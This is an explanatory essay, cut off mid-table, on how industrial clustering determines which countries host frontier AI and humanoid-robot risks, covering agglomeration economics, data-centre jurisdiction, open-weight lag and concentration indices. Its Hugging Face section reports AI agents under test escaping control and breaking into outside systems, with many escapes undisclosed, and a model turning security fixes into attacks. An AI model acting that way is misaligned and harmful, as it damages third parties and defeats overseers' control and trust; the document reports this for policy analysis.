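# How industrial clusters and capital determine which countries host the risks of frontier AI and humanoid robots

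## Why AI and robotics firms gather in a few places

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China develop most of it, using advanced chips made mainly in Taiwan. Humanoid robots, which have a roughly human shape with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base, come mostly from a few regions of China. Governments worry about both because a capable model might help someone break into a power company's network, and a robot with bad software can injure the person working next to it. To limit such dangers, a government can use an export control, which requires a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. It can also back a safety standard, an agreed technical specification for safe design, testing or management, which is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Either tool works only on firms within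 the government's reach, so it matters where the laboratories, data centres and factories are.

AI and robotics firms gather in a few places, a pattern that economists have been trying to explain in other industries since the nineteenth century. An industrial cluster is a geographic concentration of firms, suppliers, skilled workers and institutions in related industries that gain from being near one another. These gains, called agglomeration economies, are the savings and extra productivity that a firm gets from its neighbours. Economists developed these ideas by studying the cutlery, carpet and car industries, and the ideas fit robots somewhat better than they fit AI models.

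### Marshall's three causes

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the English economist Alfred Marshall gave the account of industrial clusters that most later writers start from. An industry might first settle somewhere for the coal or clay, because a nearby royal court bought fine goods, or because a king had invited foreign weavers. Marshall thought it would then probably stay for a long time, because people in the same skilled trade gain so much from working near one another.

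Firms in a cluster benefit partly from a shared pool of labour. Employers go where they expect to find plenty of people with the skills they need, and those people go where many employers want their skills. The owner of an isolated factory struggles to replace a specialist, and a specialist who loses a job there has no other employer nearby. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI laboratories, both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a researcher can leave one for the other without moving house. In robotics, a control engineer who leaves Boston Dynamics can look for work at the other robot makers that formed around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

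Neighbouring firms also share suppliers. Marshall observed that a small firm doing one step of production for a whole district can keep highly specialised machinery busy, even when no single customer could justify buying it. Around Taiwan's chip factories, other companies package and test chips and build them into servers for AI data centres. Robot makers in the Chinese city of Shenzhen can buy motors, batteries and gears from firms that already supply drone and electric-car makers.

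Know-how also spreads more easily when firms are close together. In a district full of one trade, Marshall wrote, "the mysteries of the trade become no mysteries", and people soon improve on each other's ideas. AI laboratories seldom publish everything they learn from a large training run, such as which mixture of data worked or why the run kept failing, but the people who did the work take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Know-how in legged robotics took a similar path when Marc Raibert, who had studied hopping and running machines at MIT's Leg Laboratory, founded Boston Dynamics nearby in 1992.

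Know-how is the hardest of these causes to verify, because hiring and purchases leave records but informal conversations do not. Marshall also saw that skills can spread to other places. He argued that cheap freight concentrates industries, because each place can buy what it lacks from far away. Cheap travel disperses them, in his view, because skilled workers can move. English mechanics, for example, had gone abroad and taught people in almost every part of the world to use and even build English machinery.

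### How a head start can last

Marshall's causes explain why a cluster holds together better than they explain why one region ends up with the industry when another looks just as suitable. The American economist Paul Krugman (1991) explained the latter with a feedback loop in *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography*. Factories go where the buyers are, and many of those buyers work in or own other factories. The loop depends on increasing returns, meaning a factory's cost per unit falls as its output rises, so a firm prefers one big plant to several small ones.

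A stripped-down version from his Nobel lecture, *The Increasing Returns Revolution in Trade and Geography* (2008), makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose two regions, East and West, together buy 1,000 robots a year. A manufacturer in East can ship robots to West or open a second factory there, which adds $300,000 a year in fixed costs. Some buyers cannot move, and they split evenly between the regions. The rest belong to the robot industry itself and can settle anywhere. (The figures here are invented.)

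| Buyers who can move | Shipping cost per robot | Robots sold in West | Yearly cost of shipping to West | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | 500 | $500,000 | A factory in each region |
| 60%, all now in East | $1,000 | 200 | $200,000 | One factory, in East |
| 60%, all now in East | $2,000 | 200 | $400,000 | A factory in each region |

Under Krugman's condition, a concentration sustains itself if F > τS(1 − μ)/2, where F is the fixed cost of a second factory, τ is the cost of shipping one unit, S is the size of the whole market and μ is the share of the market that can move. The middle row meets this condition because F is $300,000 and the right side of the inequality is $200,000.

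The same row shows how the industry becomes locked in to East. A manufacturer with a single factory in West would pay $800,000 a year to ship 800 robots east, while a rival in East pays $200,000 to ship 200 robots west. To attract that one firm, West would have to save it more than $600,000 a year on something else, such as land or tax. Yet if every mobile firm and buyer moved to West together, they would be exactly as well off as before, because East's only advantage is that it had the industry first.

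The 1991 model adds factors this sketch leaves out, including wages, prices and competition between firms. Krugman expressed transport cost as the fraction of each shipment lost on the journey. With manufactures at 30 per cent of spending and moderate economies of scale, losing half of each shipment draws workers back to the smaller region, and industry spreads out. If only a quarter is lost, workers gather in the larger region. His formula also shows whether a single firm could profitably leave the cluster. Its sales would be about 1.25 times what it needs to break even when half of each shipment is lost, and about 0.78 times when a quarter is lost. A modest fall in transport costs can therefore cause dispersed industry to concentrate, and a small early lead decides which region it concentrates in. Krugman remarked in the lecture that the Santa Clara valley was naturally suited to apricots,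 not semiconductors.

Krugman's explanation fits robotics firms because robots are heavy and their makers buy parts from one another. But a company can send a trained AI model across the world for almost nothing, and in Krugman's full model, location does not matter when transport is free. Most of the explanation for why AI laboratories cluster must therefore come from the pool of skilled workers and shared know-how that Marshall described.

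Krugman acknowledged that the 1991 model covers only manufacturing in general and "says nothing about the localization of particular industries". By 2008 he suspected that the forces it describes were weakening. An index of regional specialisation in American manufacturing had peaked between the world wars and then fallen sharply, though he said outdated industry categories might explain some of the fall.

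### What happened in Silicon Valley and Boston

A region can also lose a head start. AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994) compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the ring road outside Boston where much of the American computer industry grew up. Both regions had strong universities and large amounts of military research money, and in 1975 they had roughly equal numbers of technology jobs. Over the next fifteen years Silicon Valley added about 150,000 of these jobs, three times as many as Route 128.

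Saxenian attributed the difference to how firms dealt with one another. The big Route 128 companies made most of their own components, guarded their information and expected staff to stay. In Silicon Valley, engineers changed employers often and discussed their work with competitors, and firms relied on outside suppliers. When Japanese producers took the memory-chip market, Silicon Valley's engineers and firms could regroup around new products. Boston's minicomputer makers had a harder time when customers switched to workstations and personal computers.

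The comparison is persuasive as history, but it covers only two regions, and they sold different products. Perhaps minicomputers were the worse product to depend on. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson later offered another explanation, which was that California courts refused to enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor, while Massachusetts courts enforced them. If he was right, state law accounts for much of the openness that Saxenian admired.

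In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Enrico Moretti (2021) used the patent records of 109,846 inventors in the United States to test whether people patent more when their local cluster, meaning the inventors in the same field and city, is bigger. He followed individuals over time and compared each person with the same person in other years, which removes the objection that big clusters simply contain better inventors. His main estimate was an elasticity of 0.0676. At that elasticity, a cluster ten times as large would go with about 17 per cent more patents per inventor, and one twice as large with just under 5 per cent more.

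That correlation could have other causes. Inventors might move to a big cluster just as their careers take off, or a local subsidy might raise both the number of inventors and the number of patents. Moretti tested for each possibility separately, but Michael Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors: Comment*, found a serious fault in both tests. The first was meant to follow inventors before and after a move, but it did not use the change in cluster size that the move produced. When Wiebe rebuilt the test, the effect disappeared. The subsidy test relied on yearly changes in the number of inventors in other cities, but the code had not sorted the data by city, so it subtracted one city's figure from another's. After Wiebe corrected the code, the result was no longer statistically significant.

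The journal that had published Moretti's study accepted the comment. Wiebe's post *Moretti replication published in AER* lists eight smaller problems. One concerns citations. With a more standard treatment of them, patent quality falls as clusters grow, which reverses one of the study's findings. Wiebe suggests that large firms in big cities may file many patents mainly for use in lawsuits.

Clusters may still help invention, as Wiebe notes that errors in the record of who moved when could hide a real effect. But the 17 per cent figure is now best read as a correlation, so policies that treat it as a benefit of bigger clusters have lost their main evidence. The criticism does not affect the finding that inventors are concentrated in a few places. By Moretti's figures, the ten largest clusters hold 69 per cent of American inventors in computer science, 77 per cent in semiconductors and 59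 per cent in biology.

### What counts as a cluster

Moretti could count clusters because he defined each one as a single field in a single city. Governments usually borrow a much looser definition from Michael Porter (2000), who in *Location, Competition, and Economic Development* called a cluster a "geographically proximate group of interconnected companies and associated institutions in a particular field", whose members have things in common or complement one another. A cluster may cover a single city or cross a national border, as he thought one did between southern Germany and German-speaking Switzerland. For Porter, "high tech" is too broad to be a cluster because its firms have too little to do with one another, and a single industry is too narrow because it leaves out the suppliers and universities. Official statistics can miss a cluster entirely. Porter found more than 400 companies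 connected with medical devices in Massachusetts, with at least 39,000 jobs, scattered across categories such as plastic products and electronic equipment.

The geographers Ron Martin and Peter Sunley (2001) criticized this flexibility in the definition of a cluster in *Deconstructing Clusters*. They called the cluster a "chaotic concept" because the word covered quite different kinds and sizes of concentration, and they thought policymakers liked it partly because it was vague. If the definition doesn't specify how near firms must be or how closely they must deal with one another, no evidence can show that a place is not a cluster.

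A usable definition of a cluster has to answer these questions: which industries belong, how strong the links between firms must be, how specialised the area must be, how large it may be, and how densely the firms must sit within it. For humanoid robots, a cluster might be defined as at least ten firms that assemble complete humanoids or make their joints, all within two hours' drive of one another. Those trades would have to employ at least five times their national share of workers in the area, and the assemblers would have to buy at least half of their joints locally. The thresholds are arbitrary, but anyone with the data could check whether an area meets them, and some well-known robot towns might not.

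Porter's definition allows a cluster to cross a legal border, because suppliers and ideas do. For regulation, the definition must also take the border into account. Licensing rules change there, so a cluster that spans two jurisdictions has to be split before anyone can say whose rules apply.

### The layers of AI and the parts of a robot

AI is also too broad a field to count as one industry. *The geography of AI firms*, a 2026 Bank for International Settlements working paper by Kumar Rishabh and Vatsala Shreeti, divides AI production into five layers. The examples in the table are illustrative.

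| Layer | What its firms provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips, circuit boards, servers and networking equipment | Nvidia |
| Cloud infrastructure | Data centres and rented computing | Amazon Web Services |
| Data tools | Data, labelling, and software for training and running models | Scale AI |
| Models | General-purpose machine-learning models | OpenAI |
| Applications | Products built on models, for medicine, law, driving and so on | Waymo |

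The United States and China, which have about three-quarters of the firms in the study, are active in all five layers of the AI industry. In Taiwan and South Korea most of the industry's market value is in compute, while in Canada, Israel and Australia most of it is in applications. Rishabh and Shreeti also find that economies with a larger manufacturing sector tend to have AI industries that cover the layers less evenly, perhaps because existing factories draw investment towards hardware. The data cover only 32 economies, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Marshall, who would have expected a new trade to grow where an older one has left suppliers and skills.

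A humanoid robot combines several of these layers in one machine. It is a form of embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world. Its body consists of a frame, shell, hands and battery. It may need several dozen actuators to move its joints, each typically combining an electric motor with gears or a screw that trades speed for force. Its sensors include cameras, gauges that measure each joint's angle, and a device in the torso that detects tilt and acceleration. An onboard computer processes the sensor signals and runs the control model, the software that determines how the robot should move.

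Suppose someone asks the robot to pick up a box. The cameras send images to the onboard computer, and the control model uses them and the instruction to work out where the hands should go. Faster software turns that plan into commands for each motor hundreds of times a second, and corrects them as the weight of the box shifts the robot's balance. The actuators could come from one country and the computer's chip from another, while the manufacturer trains the control model in a data centre in a third and later replaces it over the internet.

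The location of the robot industry is therefore a poor guide to where robots might do harm. A robot made in Shenzhen can injure someone in whichever warehouse it works, and the fault may lie in software that engineers wrote somewhere else. AI's risks can also arise far from its industry. Taiwan's chip factories make much of the world's frontier AI possible, though the laboratories that train the models are mostly elsewhere. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, people can run it in countries with almost no AI industry. The number of AI firms in a place is also a poor measure of its risk, since three hundred firms writing billing software on top of other companies' models create very little danger, while a single laboratory in a town with no other AI firm could be training a model that can break into power grids.

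## Working out where a given risk arises

"AI risk" is too broad to locate until we specify an event, who causes it and who suffers from it. Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers. The model's engineers work in San Francisco for a company incorporated in Delaware. The model runs on servers in Ireland, the criminals live in Brazil, and the hospital is in Portugal. An analyst would place this risk in San Francisco if they counted AI firms, but in Portugal if they counted victims.

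To trace a risk, an analyst needs to find where engineers develop the system, where its owner has its legal seat, where the machines are located, where people use the system, and where the harm occurs. A company's legal seat is the jurisdiction where it, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered or incorporated. A host jurisdiction is a country or state where a laboratory, data centre or factory is located, and a large company has many host jurisdictions.

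The places matter because different people could prevent the event in each. The engineers in San Francisco could train the model to refuse such requests. The operator of the Irish data centre could cut off the account, the Brazilian police could arrest the group, and the hospital could repair its network. The United States government could give the developer orders that cover its servers abroad. Some of these options would disappear if the group had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, because no Irish data centre would be involved and the developer would have no account to close.

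The table shows in which of the five places each of six risks arises. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they fail to stop it in time. Anyone who steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model.

| Risk | Where engineers develop it | Owner's legal seat | Where the machines stand | Where people use it | Where harm lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
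| Loss of control inside a laboratory | The laboratory | Usually the laboratory's own country | The data centre running the test, perhaps abroad | Inside the company | Any network the system can reach |
| Theft of model weights | The laboratory that trained the model | The country of the company that lost them | Every site that stores a copy | Wherever the thief runs the copy | The owner first, then the thief's targets |
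| Cyber misuse | The laboratory | The country that can order the developer to block users | A cloud data centre, or the attacker's own computers | The attacker's location | The victim's network, often abroad |
| Robot accidents and hacking | The robot factory and the software team | The robot maker's country, or its parent's | The robot, and the servers that send it updates | A warehouse, factory or home | Beside the robot; after a hack, perhaps many sites |
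| Military use | A laboratory or arms company | The country that can forbid or compel the sale | Military data centres, or the weapon | A command post or battlefield | The battlefield and nearby towns |
| Supply interruption | Chip and component designers' offices | The supplier's country, which can halt exports | The factory or port that stops | Data centres and robot plants awaiting parts | Countries that depend on those plants |

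A laboratory can lose control of a model, or have its weights stolen, before the model has any customers. A law that applies only once a product is on sale therefore comes too late to prevent either. A country can deal more easily with robot accidents on its own territory, because a workplace inspector can examine the machine and order it switched off without knowing where its software was trained. Hacking is harder for one country to contain, since a flaw in a maker's update servers could affect all its robots in every country on the same day.

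Military use is awkward because the user may be the same government that would otherwise regulate the developer. The countries that lose the most from a supply interruption may have no authority over the factory that stopped.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. Both companies are American. OpenAI is a Delaware company with its main offices in San Francisco, according to an unrelated complaint by the Florida Attorney General. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris.

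Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had informed law enforcement of an intrusion into its systems but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the models were its own and had been taking an internal test, so the developer was also the user. Neither company's July statement said which country the servers were in.

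The authorities that acted did not need to know where the risk arose. California could act because OpenAI has its headquarters there. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general subpoenaed the company in September and sued it in a San Francisco court on 16 November. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by developing models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

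The investigation also shows why being close to the developer helps. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these cases. A government with no power over the company would have had to rely on the published number.

Other American states acted even though neither company had its headquarters there. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August. Alabama had already joined a coalition of states, 15 according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, that was demanding information from OpenAI. The coalition argued, in the words of the Iowa Attorney General, that OpenAI's failings posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to their states". These states were relying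 on where future harm might occur, a looser connection than a headquarters but one that almost any government could claim.

The European Union bases its claim on where people use the models, so its AI Act covers developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had got into three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the European AI Office, which has had enforcement powers only since 2 August, found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and formally requested more.

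It is less clear whether the Act covers a test inside a laboratory. Lawyers cited an exemption for research, and TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that the relevant duties begin once a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI said that the main model responsible was a research prototype it never meant to release. But its July statement said that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so one could argue that the duties applied. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concluded that OpenAI did have to report this incident, though the Act may not cover future ones. If a government's rules depend on where a model is used, it is unclear whether they cover a dangerous model that no one outside the company uses.

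Jurisdiction was also unusually simple because one American company's agents had attacked another American company. If the victim had been a Brazilian bank, Brazil's government would have had the strongest grievance but might have been less able than the US government to make OpenAI answer questions.

### Who has authority over a data centre

The servers hardly mattered to the legal response, yet many governments hope to regulate AI through data centres because they are large, fixed and easy to find. Most countries have no such data centres to regulate. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) listed the cloud regions, or groups of linked data centres in one area, of six leading cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, in October 2023. They also recorded which of Nvidia's AI chips customers could rent in each region. They found 187 regions in 39 countries.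 Only 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered AI chips, and China and the United States together had 49 of the 101.

They then sorted the countries by the quality of their chips. "Compute North" was the United States, China and 15 others (counting Hong Kong separately) that offered Nvidia's A100 or H100, the chips best suited to training large models at the time. Thirteen "Compute South" countries had only the older V100, which is adequate for running a finished model. The rest of the world was a "Compute Desert". A government in the North could require an audit before a developer trains a model on its territory. One in the South would have little say in how developers make models but could decide which finished models may run on local machines, while one in the Desert could do neither.

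Taiwan was placed in the Compute South despite its chip factories, because its only cloud region offered V100s. Finland was placed in the Compute Desert although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. The census covered only Nvidia chips for rent in commercial clouds, so it left out public supercomputers, Google's own AI chips and the private data centres of companies such as Meta.

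It also counted regions, not chips. It found 27 regions with AI chips in China and 22 in the United States, but these counts are weak evidence of which country had more compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. The cloud companies keep chip numbers secret, but experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally thought that American regions had more chips of any given type.

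The interviews suggest that training stays more concentrated than use because a developer can send a training job to a distant data centre with little loss of speed. Cloud companies therefore put their best chips near the first big AI laboratories and had little reason to install them elsewhere. Krugman described the same sort of early lead for factories. A voice assistant, by contrast, needs a server near its users, or they notice the delay. A risk that arises in training therefore probably involves machines in one of a few countries, while a risk that arises in use could involve dozens of countries.

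A later study by the same researchers, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, widened the census to nine cloud companies with about 70 per cent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, it counted 225 regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Of those countries, 24 could train models. Some of the increase must come from adding companies, so it does not measure growth alone. The study also proposed asking who owns the data centres and who supplies their chips, as well as where they are.

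Ownership can greatly change where a risk appears to arise. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, and used ordinary searches where it found nothing clear. People checked every entry against news stories, government announcements and industry reports. The search ended in the third quarter of 2024 and found projects in 123 countries worth $360 billion. For each project, they looked for the operator, the company that runs the data centre or provides its cloud services.

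| Nationality of operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China (at home or abroad) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other host countries' own companies | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for almost half of the investment, because their projects tend to be larger. Investment is a better guide to compute than the number of projects, but it is still rough, because a dollar buys different amounts of computing in different countries and large customers get discounts.

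Richardson and colleagues used the 48 per cent to estimate how much of the world's compute the American government could claim authority over. They took an industry estimate that 54 per cent stands on American soil and added the American-run share of the remainder:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The 76 per cent estimate depends heavily on missing data. It would rise to 93 per cent if American companies also ran every project with an unknown operator. Including missing Chinese projects would lower it, and Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that public information on China is thin. If China had 15 of the 46 percentage points outside the United States and American companies ran none of them, the estimate would fall to about 69 per cent. An analyst should therefore not treat 76 per cent as a measurement, but could reasonably say "roughly 70 to 90 per cent".

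A government can also claim authority over a site without controlling what runs there. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets investigators demand data from American companies wherever the servers are, but it doesn't let the government decide which models may run on them. The host country has its own laws, and if the two countries' rules conflict, the operator may have to break one set or close the site. The operator's nationality doesn't determine who is using the chips either, since a developer can rent them in a third country.

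An analyst should record both the host jurisdiction and the operator's legal seat for every data centre. Governments that build at home to escape foreign authority often overlook the operator's legal seat. Excluding China, companies known to come from the host country ran only 11 per cent of the investment in this sample.

### How long a capability stays where it was built

Even a complete map of laboratories and data centres goes out of date as other developers catch up. The most useful warning of this is the lag of open-weight models, or how long they take to match closed models. Once they catch up, capabilities that were confined to computers chosen by a closed model's developer are available in models that people can copy to computers anywhere.

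In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used general benchmark scores to measure how many days open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a longer lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

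The figures differ partly because they measure different skills. A general score averages many abilities, and a model can write good code or answer science questions much earlier than it can carry out a long attack on a network. On its general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, clearly shorter than its figure for cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar lag, about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

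The measured gap between open models and the frontier also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers of open-weight models may be tuning them to the public questions. If so, general scores built from public tests make the models look closer to the frontier than they are.

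The lag also depends on which release date is used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the model went on sale through Moonshot's own servers on 23 October, with the weights promised by 4 November. Counting from 23 October instead of 4 November makes the lag 12 days shorter, although nobody could yet download the model. The lag shrinks with each new open-weight release and grows again as closed models improve, so a figure for a single day can differ noticeably from the year's average.

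All these estimates count from a closed model's public release, but laboratories have their models before then. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. If a laboratory kept a new model to itself for six months and open-weight models caught up four months after its release, only closed developers would have had the capability for ten months. The count should start when the model first works inside the laboratory for loss of control or theft, and at release for cyber misuse by the public. For such misuse, the cybersecurity figure is a better guide than the general one.

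On that figure, a new ability to attack networks would be available to anyone with suitable hardware about half a year after its release. If a government takes a year to write a rule for the original developer, most of the people who have the ability may by then fall outside the rule. Open-weight models can do harm even when they are behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which one such model, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

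Using this capability still requires computing hardware. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it launched an earlier model, Kimi K3, because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) explained that publishing the weights would let other organisations run and modify the model on their own computers. Most people do not own the hardware to run a model that size, so the next place to look for the risk is the data centres that can. Smaller models need less hardware, which leaves even less to regulate.

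Hugging Face's response to the break-in shows that a model can be used far from where it was developed. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading models hosted by their developers, but safety filters blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. No one in China had to approve the work or know about it. An attacker could have used the model in the same way.

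Robots spread far more slowly than AI models that anyone can download. As an illustration, a factory that builds 1,000 humanoids a month needs ten months to supply 10,000 of them, while 10,000 people could download a model in a day. Each robot crosses the border as freight that customs officers can inspect, and it needs spare parts for as long as it works. If a robot design turns out to be dangerous, its maker can recall the machines and a government can stop the next shipment, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. A country that wants to build its own humanoids also needs factories and parts suppliers, which take much longer to set up than a file takes to copy.

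A manufacturer can replace the control model in thousands of robots overnight, so a robot that passed inspection may behave differently the next day. An analyst therefore has to trace a robot's body through factories and shipments, and its software through the company that writes it and the servers that deliver it.

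## Measuring how concentrated an industry is

After identifying whether a risk comes from laboratories, data centres or robot factories, an analyst needs to measure how much of that activity each country has. A "concentrated" industry can mean one that a place has far more of than its size would suggest, one that is almost entirely in a few countries, or one whose firms are closer together than they would be by chance. Economists use a different index for each meaning, and an industry can score high on one and low on another.

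### Three indices

The location quotient (LQ) is an industry's share of activity in a region divided by its share in a larger reference area:

LQ = (e / t) ÷ (E / T)

Here e is the number of industry workers in the region and t is the region's whole workforce, while E and T are the same figures for the reference area. A quotient of 1 means the industry employs the same share of workers in the region as in the reference area. The trades in the humanoid cluster defined earlier had to employ at least five times their national share of workers, which means a quotient of at least 5.

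The formula also works with firms and economic output in place of workers. Rishabh and Shreeti found 42 of their 1,246 AI firms, or 3.4 per cent, in Israel. Israel produces roughly 0.5 per cent of world output, so its quotient is about 7. The United States has nearly 700 of the firms but produces about 26 per cent of world output, so its quotient is only about 2. Because the quotient corrects for size, it can make small places look more important than they are, and a single large employer can give a small town a very high score. The quotient also depends on the reference area. San Francisco's is lower when the city is compared with the rest of California than with the whole United States.

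The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) makes no correction for size. It is the sum of squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of each country's share of an industry. It runs from near 0, when many countries have equal shares, to 1, when one country has everything. Squaring gives larger shares disproportionate weight, so a country with 70 per cent adds 0.49 to the index and one with 10 per cent adds 0.01. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of countries with equal shares that would produce the same score.

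Competition authorities use the HHI to measure how concentrated a market is among companies. Under the American merger guidelines of 2023, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 0.18. That threshold is a poor guide for countries because their economies differ so much in size. An industry distributed in proportion to world output would already score about 0.1. The score also depends on how the analyst draws borders, and treating the euro area as one economy raises it.

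In 1997 the economists Glenn Ellison and Edward Glaeser proposed an index that tests for chance. They imagined factories landing like darts on a map where each region's area matches its share of all employment. Their index, γ, measures how much more tightly the real factories are grouped than the darts would be:

γ = (G / (1 − X) − H) / (1 − H)

G is the sum of the squared differences between each region's share of the industry's employment and its share of all employment. X is the sum of the regions' squared shares of all employment. H is an HHI for the factories, based on each one's share of the industry's workers. If factories were located at random, γ would be zero on average. Ellison and Glaeser considered an industry highly concentrated if its γ was above 0.05.

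### Why a handful of firms always looks concentrated

The formula includes H because an industry with very few firms looks concentrated even if they locate as far apart as possible. Three factories of equal size can be in at most three countries, so their HHI cannot fall below 0.33.

Suppose a country has ten regions with equal workforces. The table compares two industries that have the same regional shares but different numbers of equal-sized factories.

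| | Five factories | Fifty factories |
|---|---|---|
| Factories in the leading region | 2 | 20 |
| Factories in each of three other regions | 1 | 10 |
| HHI by region | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| H | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Ellison-Glaeser index | 0 | 0.18 |

In both cases G is 0.18 and X is 0.1, so G / (1 − X) is 0.20. With five factories, H cancels this out. If five factories were placed at random among ten equal regions, at least two would share a region about 70 per cent of the time, so chance can easily explain the pair, but it is very unlikely to explain twenty out of fifty factories in one region.

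The Ellison-Glaeser index requires the size of every factory or data centre, which companies often keep secret. It also treats neighbouring regions the same as distant ones, and it cannot distinguish firms that gathered to share workers from firms that all wanted the same cheap electricity. The index's correction for chance may not matter for regulation, since a country with one of the world's five riskiest laboratories hosts the risk even if the laboratory ended up there by luck.

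The small number of frontier AI developers does not explain why they are concentrated in one country. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers with the most compute are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta. All five have their legal seats in the United States. If each developer's country were chosen at random, with odds proportional to each country's share of world output, the chance of all five being American would be about 1 in 800.

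### Counting AI firms

The best count of AI firms in general comes from a Bank for International Settlements study by Rishabh and Shreeti. They started with the firms that PitchBook, a commercial database of public and private companies, tags as AI and machine learning, big data, or cloud and development operations. They included the last two tags because chip designers and cloud providers often lack the AI one. They then used GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, to separate firms that produce AI from those that only use it or have nothing to do with it. Finally, they checked each economy by hand over several rounds and added firms that the tags had missed.

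The same model assigned each firm to one of the five layers of AI production, with a second layer for firms that work in two. It had only a short description and some keywords for each firm, and some of the results are debatable. Wipro and HCL Technologies, two Indian companies that mainly advise on and assemble other people's systems, ended up in cloud infrastructure because no other layer fitted better.

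The study covers only firms worth more than $500 million, because data on smaller ones is poor. The HHI follows directly from the counts for 2025:

| Economy | AI firms | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | nearly 700 | 56% | 0.316 |
| China | about 250 | 20% | 0.040 |
| Euro area | 59 | 4.7% | 0.002 |
| Israel | 42 | 3.4% | 0.001 |
| United Kingdom | 40 | 3.2% | 0.001 |
| All others | about 155 | 12% | under 0.002 |
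| **Total** | **1,246** | **100%** | **about 0.36** |

The valuation floor probably favours the United States, where investors tend to value young companies highly. It also excludes university and government laboratories, which have no valuation. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it is part of an American company and has no share price of its own, so a count like this would normally leave it out of Britain's total.

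Counting an industry's activities by company headquarters can give very different results from counting them by where they take place. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries hold a position in each. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four, including chip packaging and testing.

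Ranking countries by the total value of their firms, rather than the number, also changes the order. Israel is fourth by number but outside the top ten by value. Taiwan has only 20 firms but is fourth by value, and together those firms are worth more than twice Taiwan's annual output.

### Comparing firms, compute and humanoids

The same index can be worked out for compute and for humanoid robots, although the data are thinner. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Those two shares alone give:

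0.72² + 0.10² = 0.53

The other 18 per cent could add almost nothing if many countries share it, or up to 0.03 if one country has it all. For humanoids, China's share of about 85 per cent gives 0.85² = 0.72, and the rest of the world can add at most 0.02.

| What is counted | Largest shares | HHI | Equal-sized countries with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI firms worth over $500 million | US 56%, China 20% | about 0.36 | 2.8 |
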